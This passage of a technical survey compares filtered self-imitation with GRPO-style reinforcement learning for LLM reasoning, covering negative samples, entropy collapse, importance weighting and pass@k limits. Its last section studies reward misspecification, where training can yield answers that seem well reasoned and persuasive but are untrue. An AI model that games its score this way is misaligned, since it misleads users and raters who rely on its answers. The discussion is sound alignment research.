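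With ε = 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token in a correct answer once it is 20% above its old value. In GRPO, training also stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer once it has fallen by 20%. RAFT++ differs from GRPO only in the values of A, which it sets to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

Xiong and colleagues scored each model by its average accuracy over 16 sampled answers per question on three benchmarks: Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench. Two versions of their paper give different scores for the Qwen model. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks, in percent.

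| Method | Qwen 7B, version A | Qwen 7B, version B | LLaMA 3B, version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | 49.9 | 52.3 | 26.3 |
| PPO | 51.8 | 52.5 | 27.0 |
| REINFORCE | 52.9 | 53.9 | 23.4 |
| RAFT++ | 52.5 | 56.1 | 27.5 |
| GRPO | 53.9 | 56.3 | 29.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | – | 56.4 | – |

RAFT++ nearly ties with GRPO in version B but is 1.4 points behind in version A. On the LLaMA model, it is 1.9 points behind. These gaps are small compared with the total improvement over the starting models. The ranking of RAFT++ and REINFORCE depends on the version, and REINFORCE, which uses every failed attempt, is the worst method on LLaMA.

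RAFT performed worse with the unclipped ratio than without the ratio. Xiong and colleagues suggest that rare but extreme ratios cause very large updates. The ratio multiplies the gradient, so without a limit, a correct answer can have a larger effect on the update as its probability rises.

RAFT++, which discards failed attempts, learned faster than GRPO at first. Around iteration 100 its progress slowed sharply, and GRPO later overtook it. A comparison that stopped after 100 iterations would therefore have made discarding failures look better.

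### Prompts on which every answer fails

To find out why GRPO beats REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues tested variants of REINFORCE on the LLaMA model. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong gave the largest gain in training reward, while dropping only prompts whose answers were all right helped little. Dropping both kinds, a variant called Reinforce-Rej, gave a slightly higher reward and steadier entropy. Dividing by the standard deviation as well added almost nothing.

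How much prompts with four wrong answers harm REINFORCE depends on how answers are scored. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four answers, which raises the probability of everything the model didn't sample, whether right or wrong. If the model can never solve the prompt, these updates average to zero and only add noise. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE would ignore prompts with four wrong answers, as RAFT and GRPO do. Such prompts are common for a weak model. If every prompt had a success rate of 14%, LLaMA's average on the test benchmarks, all four answers would fail on 55% of prompts, and uneven difficulty would raise that share.

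Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main strength is its automatic rejection of these prompts, but one of their own results doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the mean reward within each prompt also gives zero weight to groups of attempts that all earn the same reward, yet the variant that did only this moved further from the starting model without earning more reward. They suggest that instability may be the cause. Either something else in GRPO's weighting also matters, or the variants differed in a way that their description leaves out.

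*Know What You Know* (2026) puts the uniformly wrong groups back into GRPO, because GRPO otherwise learns nothing from the prompts that are hardest for the model. It gives every answer in such a group a weight of −1, scaled according to the model's entropy. Xiong and colleagues tested only the unscaled penalty, so the two papers' measurements don't contradict each other, although the papers differ on the value of these prompts.

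### Entropy collapse

Xiong and colleagues attribute the plateau of RAFT++ to its entropy, which fell much faster than GRPO's on both models. Improvement slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. They infer that the model was exploring too little, and that training on wrong answers helps maintain exploration. The KL divergence from the starting model also rose faster in RAFT++ early on, consistent with its faster early improvement.

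Another of their experiments shows that part of the plateau comes from the clipping rule rather than from the loss of failed attempts. Following DAPO, an open reinforcement-learning recipe, they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8, so a token in a correct answer could gain more probability before training stopped pushing it up. The upper limit restrains rare tokens most. At 1.2, a token with 1% probability can rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. The higher limit stabilized the entropy of RAFT++ on LLaMA, and the model did better late in training, although it still learned only from correct answers.

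Other experiments trained models on only correct samples or only wrong ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that entropy dropped rapidly with correct samples alone and stayed higher with wrong samples alone, on both training and validation data. Training on either kind alone increasingly damaged the model's reasoning as training continued. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same entropy pattern on open-ended questions. Reward grew more slowly with wrong samples alone in the first experiment, but faster in the second.

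*EntroPIC* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. Its corollary states that, with right-or-wrong rewards and an average advantage of zero, a policy gradient lowers entropy if it uses only correct samples and raises it if it uses only wrong ones. For a single prompt, this can't be true of the exact average update. The correct and wrong samples contribute to that update in the same direction, so a small step using either group must change the entropy the same way. In the earlier three-answer example, the model gives the correct answers a and b with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and the wrong answer c with 0.6. Both groups raise the entropy at first, because they take probability away from c, the most common answer.

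The opposite effects in the experiments must come from something that the exact average for one prompt leaves out, such as small batches, several steps on each batch, or the weighting of different prompts. Small batches can matter because training on successes alone lowers the logit of any correct answer missing from the batch, so a correct method can disappear by chance over many batches. Pushing down the failures in the same batch raises that logit again.

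Training on failed attempts as well doesn't entirely prevent entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines this collapse as a large fall in entropy to a very low level, with probability concentrated on few tokens. It treats collapse as a known effect of ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifier, and traces the size of the fall to the clipping threshold, steps that reuse old samples, and the diversity of the training data. More severe collapse went with worse calibration, meaning a poorer match between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

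Entropy can fall because a model moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, which is the purpose of training, or because it loses some of the correct methods. To separate the two, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) computes the entropy among correct, validly reasoned methods alone and takes its exponential to get an effective number of methods. In the three-answer example, an exact round of filtering cuts the total entropy from 0.90 to 0.56 nats but leaves the effective number at 1.75, because a and b keep their 3:1 ratio. Plain gradient ascent reduces it to about 1.2 by the time the success rate reaches 99%. The entropy curves for RAFT++ and GRPO mix the two effects, so some of the early drop in RAFT++ may reflect its faster gain in accuracy.

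### GRPO as supervised fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues compare the two procedures by simplifying GRPO. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead to new states, and rewards. For a language model, each token is an action and the state is the text so far. Adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same new state, and the only reward comes at the end.

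They argue that this reduces to a contextual bandit, the problem of choosing one of several options in a known situation and receiving one payoff. Here the prompt is the situation, each possible complete answer is an option, and the verifier's verdict is the payoff. Writing an answer token by token counts as a single choice, because the program gets no new information from its surroundings along the way.

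They then simplify GRPO's objective in five steps:

1. They drop the KL penalty, because other researchers found that it has little effect when clipping already keeps the new policy near the old one.
2. They assume that the ratio s stays within the clipping range, so that clipping has no effect. Their experiments put clipping back.
3. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so they take it out of the sum over tokens.
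4. With right-or-wrong rewards, all correct answers in a group share one advantage and all wrong answers share another, so the objective splits into a positive and a negative part.
5. They replace these two advantages, which GRPO adapts to the success rate, with constants of equal size.

The resulting rule raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with equal weights. Samineni and colleagues call it filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning and argue that GRPO is equivalent to it under these assumptions. They think reinforcement learning is useful here because it samples from the current model and filters by outcome, and that it mostly refines abilities the model already has.

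Several of the steps can be disputed. Havrilla and colleagues found that PPO needed a KL penalty to avoid collapsing after about a hundred updates, although their 2024 setup differed in many ways. Clipping also mattered in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The last step changes which answers get the most weight, since GRPO emphasizes successes when the success rate is below 50% and failures when it is above.

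The name of the result is a more basic problem. Ordinary fine-tuning has no step that lowers the probability of a text, and neither do STaR, RAFT and ReST. Samineni and colleagues' rule also skips groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and applies clipping and the ratio s. This makes it nearly the same algorithm as Reinforce-Rej, which Xiong and colleagues describe as a small extension of the policy gradient. By definition, Reinforce-Rej drops only the uniform groups and keeps the wrong answers in mixed ones, although Samineni and colleagues write that it excludes negative samples.

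Whether the task is a bandit doesn't settle whether the training is reinforcement learning either, since bandits are the simplest kind of reinforcement-learning problem and REINFORCE applies to them. Samineni and colleagues object that GRPO gives equal credit to all tokens, without estimating how promising the answer was at each point. But REINFORCE also gives every token equal credit when the only reward comes at the end, because it weights each action by the reward that follows it. A learned value function could give tokens different credit, but it would require training a second model.

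### Testing the equivalence

Samineni and colleagues tested small Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and Countdown. In Countdown, the model has to use basic arithmetic to combine three or four two-digit numbers into a target number. All methods sampled five answers per question from the current model. The table gives percent accuracy on the test questions.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 0.5B, Countdown | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 3B, Countdown |
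|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 | 75.13 | 0.01 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 | 84.59 | 55.96 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 | – | – |
| Correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 | 81.95 | 56.92 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Both, with equal weights | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 | 83.54 | 54.91 |

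On GSM8K, training on correct answers alone came within about two to four points of GRPO. On Countdown, it reached 53.57% with the 1.5B Qwen model, against 71.43% for GRPO, and adding the wrong answers with equal weights recovered about 12 points of that 18-point gap. With the smaller Qwen model, training on correct answers alone beat GRPO by more than six points, and with the Llama model the two were about equal. The advantage of keeping failures is therefore large in one case and absent or reversed in others, and the table shows no simple rule for predicting which.

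Equal weights resemble GRPO more closely than filtering does, coming within two points of it in five of the six columns. The resemblance is weaker on MATH-500, a set of harder problems used to test the models trained on GSM8K. There, the Llama 3B model's score rose from 40.80% to 49.40% with equal weights but fell to 34.00% with GRPO. Equivalent procedures shouldn't differ by 15 points, although neither model had trained for this test.

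Training on wrong answers alone matched the other methods on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown. Answer format may partly explain the difference. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for mathematics, scored 0.07% on GSM8K before training and 82.4% after GRPO. Such a large jump probably means the verifier at first rejected answers because of their format. Making badly formatted answers less likely may be enough to fix this, because the model is already likely to get the arithmetic right. On Countdown, the model almost never reaches the target before training, and making one wrong answer less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely.

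The results for larger models are less informative. Equal weights scored 83.7% and GRPO 82.4% with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while with Qwen3-8B equal weights scored 91.5% and GRPO 92.1%. In these runs the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and did not report training on correct answers alone, the variant that corresponds to filtered imitation.

*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) calls GRPO a de facto standard for training models to reason, but the evidence about its advantage over filtering comes only from fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

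### Longer answers

Failures also affect how much a model writes. GRPO averages its objective over the tokens in each answer, so it divides the advantage by the answer's length. With an advantage of −0.58, each token in a wrong answer has a weight of −0.0029 if the answer is 200 tokens long and −0.0007 if it is 800. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

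Samineni and colleagues tracked answer length while training the 1.5B Qwen model on Countdown. Under GRPO, the number of wrong answers fell, but the remaining ones got shorter at first and then much longer. Correct answers became only slightly longer. Training with equal weights on correct and wrong answers showed the same pattern, while training on correct answers alone kept the length of both roughly constant. They conclude that growing answer length, which DeepSeek's researchers had presented as a sign that R1 was learning to reflect and check its work, is mainly a side effect of how GRPO spreads its penalty.

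The experiment supports the claim that including failures in training lengthens answers, but it doesn't show that dividing by length is the cause, because every method that included failures also divided by length. Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division, would allow a direct test. The wrong answers late in training may also come from harder questions than those at the start.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also finds that training on wrong samples alone produces longer answers and training on correct samples alone produces shorter ones, but it gives another reason. Rewarding successes favours the most efficient route to the answer, while lowering the probability of a failed attempt's tokens does not favour brevity. *EAPO* reports the same effect on open-ended questions and warns that the shortening may make the reasoning shallower.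 On this account, filtered imitation is itself biased toward short answers.

### Useful steps in wrong answers

An attempt with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 wrong answers from an open dataset of R1's output. The model then scored 41.67% on AIME24, the 2024 edition of a difficult American mathematics competition. The same training on 19,000 correct answers to the same questions led to a score of 52.75%, while the standard instruction-tuned version of the model scored 10.00%. On the 2025 edition, the three models scored 34.00%, 39.42% and 13.33%, respectively.

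Fine-tuning on failures therefore produced most of the gain. But the failures came from a much stronger model, and they contained long reasoning with checks and corrections that the Qwen model had not learned to write. The experiment shows that a model can learn a style of reasoning from wrong answers, but not that it would benefit from imitating its own mistakes.

Yang and colleagues' second experiment is closer to filtered imitation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that had already learned from R1's answers, wrote 32 answers to each question. They kept the 2,069 questions that had both right and wrong answers, which gave 66,208 answers, 14,896 of them wrong. They then trained the model on this fixed set with several methods. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

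| Method | Treatment of wrong answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 66.09 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Discards them | 64.64 |
| DPO | Lowers them relative to correct answers | 65.83 |
| GRPO on the fixed set | Negative weight | 66.61 |
| Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE | Negative weight that fades as their probability falls | 67.11 |
| Policy gradient with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | Negative weight | 67.44 |
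| The same, with step-by-step judgments | Half the negative weight on steps that look correct | 68.45 |

When the model was trained with its failed attempts discarded, its AIME24 score fell from 70.58% to 62.92%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen many of the questions with better solutions from R1, and that training on its own successes replaced those with poorer solutions that still passed the verifier. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the filtering run used a learning rate three times as high as the others.

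The best method divides each wrong answer into steps. A step counts as correct only if a language model and a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, both rate it correct. The steps that passed contain 26 million of the 118 million tokens in the wrong answers. In one example, the model has to add the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It finds the first term, the last term and the number of terms, then adds 105 and 196 incorrectly and gets the wrong total. Later it adds the terms one by one and gets the right total, 2,107, but gives the earlier, wrong total as its final answer. GRPO would penalize every token in this answer equally, including the correct addition, and filtered imitation would delete the whole answer.

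## What limits improvement over many rounds

As the model trains during a round of filtered imitation, it becomes less like the version that generated its training answers, so training on those answers approximates the current policy gradient less well. Sampling new answers from the updated model fixes this, but training still can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

### How old samples lose their value

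Let π_ref, the reference policy, be the version of the model that wrote the answers. Its answers still give the current model's average reward correctly if each one counts π/π_ref times:

J(θ) = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · r].

An answer's importance weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave an answer 30% of the time and the current model gives it 60% of the time, each copy sampled from the reference policy counts double.

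The weights become erratic for long answers, because they multiply across tokens. A 500-token answer whose tokens have each become 1% more probable has a weight of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, so a few answers can dominate the average. Filtered imitation leaves the weights out, and a simple inequality shows what this costs. For any positive number x,

x ≥ 1 + ln x,

and the two sides are equal only at x = 1. Replacing x with the importance weight and multiplying by a reward that is never negative gives

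J(θ) ≥ E_ref[r · (1 + ln(π/π_ref))] = E_ref[r · ln π] + constant.

The constant depends only on the reference policy and the reward, which training doesn't change. When r is 0 or 1, the other term rises with the log-probability of the correct answers, which filtered imitation maximizes. Qin and Springenberg, who take the inequality from earlier reinforcement-learning research, therefore say that fine-tuning on curated data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The argument fails if wrong answers have a reward of −1, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

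The table applies the bound to the earlier example, in which a and b are correct, c is wrong, and the reference policy assigns them probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

| Current probabilities of a, b and c | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 40% | 40.0% |
| 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 60% | 56.2% |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 100% | 76.7% |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 100% | 67.6% |

At the start of a round, every weight is 1 and the bound equals the success rate. Their slopes are also equal, so the first step matches a policy-gradient step. As the model improves, its success rate rises above the bound. The bound peaks when the model exactly copies the mix of correct answers, and it drops if the model then favours answer a, even though every answer is still correct.

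The bound peaks at p · (1 + ln(1/p)), where p is the reference policy's success rate. For a prompt that the reference policy solved 1% of the time, the bound never exceeds 5.6%, even if the current model always succeeds. Drawing new samples from the latest model resets the weights to 1, so the bound again equals the success rate.

### Reweighting the old samples

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound without collecting new samples. They introduce a second policy, q, and apply the same inequality to π/q instead of π/π_ref:

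J(θ) ≥ E_ref[(q/π_ref) · r · (1 + ln(π/q))].

This bound equals the objective when q = π. In their method, q is a recent copy of the model being trained, which they replace at intervals. The training loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with each answer weighted by q/π_ref, so answers that have become more likely during training count more.

They illustrate the difference with two levers. The left one pays out half the time and the right one always pays out, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The right lever supplies two-thirds of the successes, so a model that imitates them picks it two-thirds of the time and wins 83% of its attempts. With the weights, the model learns to pick the right lever every time. If it fits the reweighted data exactly each time before q is replaced, the odds of picking the right lever go from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1. Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering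 would produce the same sequence, so the weights can replace later rounds.

If the weights grew without limit, the model would learn from very few answers, so Qin and Springenberg cap each token's contribution and scale it down.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 carefully selected reasoning examples. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned the same model on these examples without weighting them, and had also tried inserting the word "Wait" to make it reason longer. The table gives percent accuracy.

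| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning, with "Wait" | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the ten-point gain over plain fine-tuning amounts to three questions. The gain on GPQA is 3.5 points, and the methods score nearly the same on MATH500.

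The examples came from another model, which Qin and Springenberg identify as Google's Gemini Flash, so the experiment doesn't test a loop of self-training. They couldn't compute Gemini's probabilities for the answers, so they used the starting model as the reference policy. The weights therefore don't correct for the policy that produced the data, and the bound doesn't strictly apply.

Their experiments with simulated robots are closer to the theory because they fitted the reference policy to the full dataset before filtering the data. Adding the weights raised the score by 9.6 points on one of the six locomotion tasks and by at most 1.6 on the other five.

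Reweighting also can't teach a model what to do in situations the old answers never reached. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that this matters when the demonstrations contain errors. It compares copying an imperfect expert's demonstrations with on-policy distillation, in which the learner makes its own attempts and gets the expert's feedback on them. To match an error-free expert, a learner that only copies needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With feedback on its own attempts, the requirement grows only polynomially.

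A rough calculation shows why length matters so much. If an expert errs on 5% of steps, and each error takes it off course, only 0.6% of its 100-step demonstrations stay on course to the end.

Answers that pass a filter are imperfect demonstrations too, since a correct result can follow a wrong step. The theorem therefore gives a reason to sample often from the current model. It doesn't guarantee that filtered imitation will work, because a filter only accepts or rejects complete answers and so gives less information than an expert's feedback.

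### Restarting or continuing

Researchers also have to choose which copy of the model to train in each round. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model, while RAFT continues from the latest one. Restarting removes any damage that earlier rounds did to the parameters. A lucky guess used for training in the second round can then affect the fifth round only through the answers that the model generates as training data. Continuing preserves what the model has learned, including skills that the newest batch doesn't use.

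Restarting from the base model takes longer as the rounds go on, because each round has to teach the model everything again. On GSM8K, Zelikman and colleagues increased the number of training steps every round until it reached 7,912 in round 30, then held it there to keep the training time manageable.

Retraining from the original model each round doesn't prevent changes that pass through the training data. Zelikman and colleagues retrained this way, but found that the model's rationales still drifted from the style of the original worked examples when the sampling prompt omitted those examples.

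They restarted training to avoid overfitting but did not report a comparison with continuing to train the same model. ReST-EM also restarted, yet its accuracy on new programming problems fell in later rounds, so restarting protects only partially at best.

The clearest measurements of what continued training can do come from reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates what a model can solve given many attempts. The table gives both in percent.

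| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones, a sign of overfitting. Over the same period, the share of new problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by 4.4 points. Restarting from the base model might recover some of this loss, because the base model can still produce solutions that the latest model has stopped giving. But none of these experiments compared restarting with continuing from the latest model in the same loop, so they don't show which is better for filtered imitation.

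### Problems that the model never solves

The loop learns only from answers that the model produces, whichever copy of the model it starts from. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that 64 samples contain a success is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%. A 50% chance would take about 6,900 samples.

If all the samples for a problem fail, a model learns nothing from that problem under either filtered imitation or GRPO. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model trained with GRPO therefore learns least from the problems that would extend its abilities most.

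More rounds give the model more chances to solve the problem. If training returns to it 100 times and draws 64 samples each time, the chance of at least one success is 47%, assuming the model's ability doesn't change. GRPO also gives more weight to a rare success. One correct answer among 64 has an advantage of 7.9, while a filter that pools all correct answers gives it the same weight as any other correct answer.

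In STaR, much of the training set went unused. On GSM8K, after 36 rounds without rationalization, the training examples covered only 25% of the questions. Ten more rounds with rationalization, which gives the model the correct answer as a hint, raised the share to 28.7%. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't begin improving with STaR even on addition.

The model can still become able to solve more problems, because learning to solve one problem changes the parameters it uses for others. STaR progressed from shorter sums to longer ones in this way. In one run with hints, Zelikman and colleagues introduced longer sums from round 20. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on numbers of that length.

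### Whether reinforcement learning reaches new solutions

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds.

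On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems given many attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Their evidence that the range of solvable problems doesn't grow is stronger than their evidence that it shrinks. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of six algorithms, the share of new problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) ended between 2.1 points below the base model's and 0.6 points above it.

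By contrast, a model fine-tuned on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek's R1, beat its own base model at every number of attempts. Much of Qin and Springenberg's gains may likewise come from the model that wrote their examples.

These experiments used policy gradients, but in theory filtered imitation has the same limit, because the model learns only from its own outputs with the failures removed.

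Critics object that success after hundreds of attempts may not measure ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of the answers is correct. Reinforcement-learning algorithms rank differently under this measure than under ordinary accuracy.

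*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses another language model to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. Under this check, the base model loses much of its apparent advantage because it often reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. The trained model's reasoning still does well under the strictest version of the check, but training brings no improvement on Minerva.

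Yue and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They read the base model's solutions to GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems. Among the hardest AIME24 problems it solved, they found one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain all the base model's successes, although the sample is small. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the same pattern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

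*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a counterexample using Manufactoria-HAS, a family of puzzles with 742 training problems and 100 test problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of them completely at pass@128, and solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. The initial failures don't prove that success was impossible, but if the model failed 128 times on each test problem, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.03%. The result shows that a well-designed training sequence can make a narrow family of problems solvable for a model. It doesn't show that ordinary training on mixed problems does so.

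Two other papers suggest why ordinary training can lose solutions that the base model had. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training reinforces problems the base model often solves and neglects those it rarely solves, and that learning some problems can make the model worse at others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyses an idealized prompt with a common group of wrong answers and a rare group of correct ones. If training draws only a few samples, it can settle on the wrong answers before a correct one appears. Discarding failures doesn't obviously prevent this, because the model still can't train on a correct answer that was never sampled.

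*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives more detailed evidence for both positions. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that, when always choosing the most probable token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could also solve these problems by sampling its answers. It succeeded 23.5% of the time on the first attempt and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting of answers, but finds that longer training also improves reasoning modestly.

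Cai and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary GRPO on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Pass@256 fell by 0.5 points on average, but results varied widely. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, while a Llama model fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500.

They then added a small number of solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models.

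Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable after training. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed on 38 problems that a base model could solve. These counts are uncertain because they don't always match the percentages in the same paper. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86.

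Ordinary GRPO beat the new method on two of the three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. The main comparison also leaves out a model trained on the teacher's solutions without GRPO afterwards, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher alone.

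## What happens when the score is wrong

Repeated sampling and selection push a model toward answers that score well, but most scores only approximate what developers want. Filtered imitation and policy-gradient training both reinforce answers that score higher than they should. Some researchers still expect selection to do less damage, because it only chooses among answers the model already produces.

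### The case for filtering

The argument appears most fully in the comments under Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training a model with a policy gradient on a reward model's scores. Shlegeris wrote that RLHF seemed no worse to him than prompting a model or filtering its outputs.

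A commenter, davidad, disagreed. He argued that human raters systematically approve of answers that look well reasoned. In internet text, looking well reasoned correlates somewhat with being coherent and consistent with other information, and a model trained to predict that text keeps part of this correlation. Filtering the model's outputs leaves the correlation in place, so an answer that passes probably has some of the quality the raters thought they were selecting. Reinforcement learning changes the model and can break the correlation, producing answers that look well reasoned but aren't.

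Sam Marks, who worked with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, put this into a small example. An imaginary model mixes three components. A adds to both the truth and the persuasiveness of an answer, B adds only to its truth, and C adds only to its persuasiveness. Their contributions a, b and c are independent random numbers from normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ. The weights α, β and γ, which can't be negative and add up to 1, determine how much the model uses each component:

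truth T = αa + βb

persuasiveness P = αa + γc

Raters can measure only P. Because a appears in both lines, more persuasive answers are truer on average:

E[T | P = p] = αμ_A + βμ_B + (p − αμ_A − γμ_C) / (1 + (γσ_C/ασ_A)²).

Suppose the weights start at one-third each, every σ is 1, and the means for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 2. The formula then becomes 0.67 + 0.5 · (p − 1). Filtering for a persuasiveness of 2 raises average truth from 0.67 to 1.17. Training that maximizes persuasiveness without a penalty puts all the weight on C, the most persuasive component, which also gives a persuasiveness of 2 but a truth of zero. The second row of the table swaps the means of A and C.

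| Means of A, B and C | Truth before (persuasiveness 1) | Truth after filtering (persuasiveness 2) | Truth after unpenalized training (persuasiveness 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

In the second row, the most persuasive component is also truthful, and training does better than filtering. The example therefore shows that training can go wrong in a way that filtering can't, but not that it usually does. Filtering also requires many samples, since only about one answer in 59 reaches a persuasiveness of 2.

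Marks himself doubted that the example explains much of what happens in practice, because best-of-n also damages quality when n is large, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. Paul Christiano pointed out that the result depends on the example's weights adding up to 1, which prevents the model from becoming more truthful and more persuasive at once. Filtering avoids this limit by drawing many samples.

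Erik Jenner gave a simpler case with no such limit. Each answer has a measured quality X and a desired quality Y, which are jointly normal and positively correlated. Drawing 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest X will probably also give a high Y. If the correlation is 0.5, the chosen answer is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in X and 1.62 in Y. A change to the model's parameters could raise X by the same amount and leave Y unchanged. Jenner said he didn't know which changes RLHF makes in practice, only that parameter updates can destroy correlations in a way that selection doesn't.

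### Penalized training also reweights the base model's answers

Shlegeris replied that the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps much of the base model's behaviour. This optimum, the exponential tilt, multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, as best-of-n and a pass-or-fail filter also do. Answers with the same score therefore keep their relative frequencies under all three methods, so their average truth is the same as in the base model.

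The penalty protects Y in Jenner's two-variable example. Raising the mean of X by 3.24 and leaving Y alone moves the distribution 7.0 nats from its starting point, but also raising the mean of Y by 1.62 reduces that to 5.25 nats. A penalized optimizer therefore raises Y too, although the reward doesn't depend on it, because high X without high Y is unusual in the base model. Christiano observed that in Marks's example, a mismatch can arise under a KL penalty only if the model can't represent the ideal distribution.

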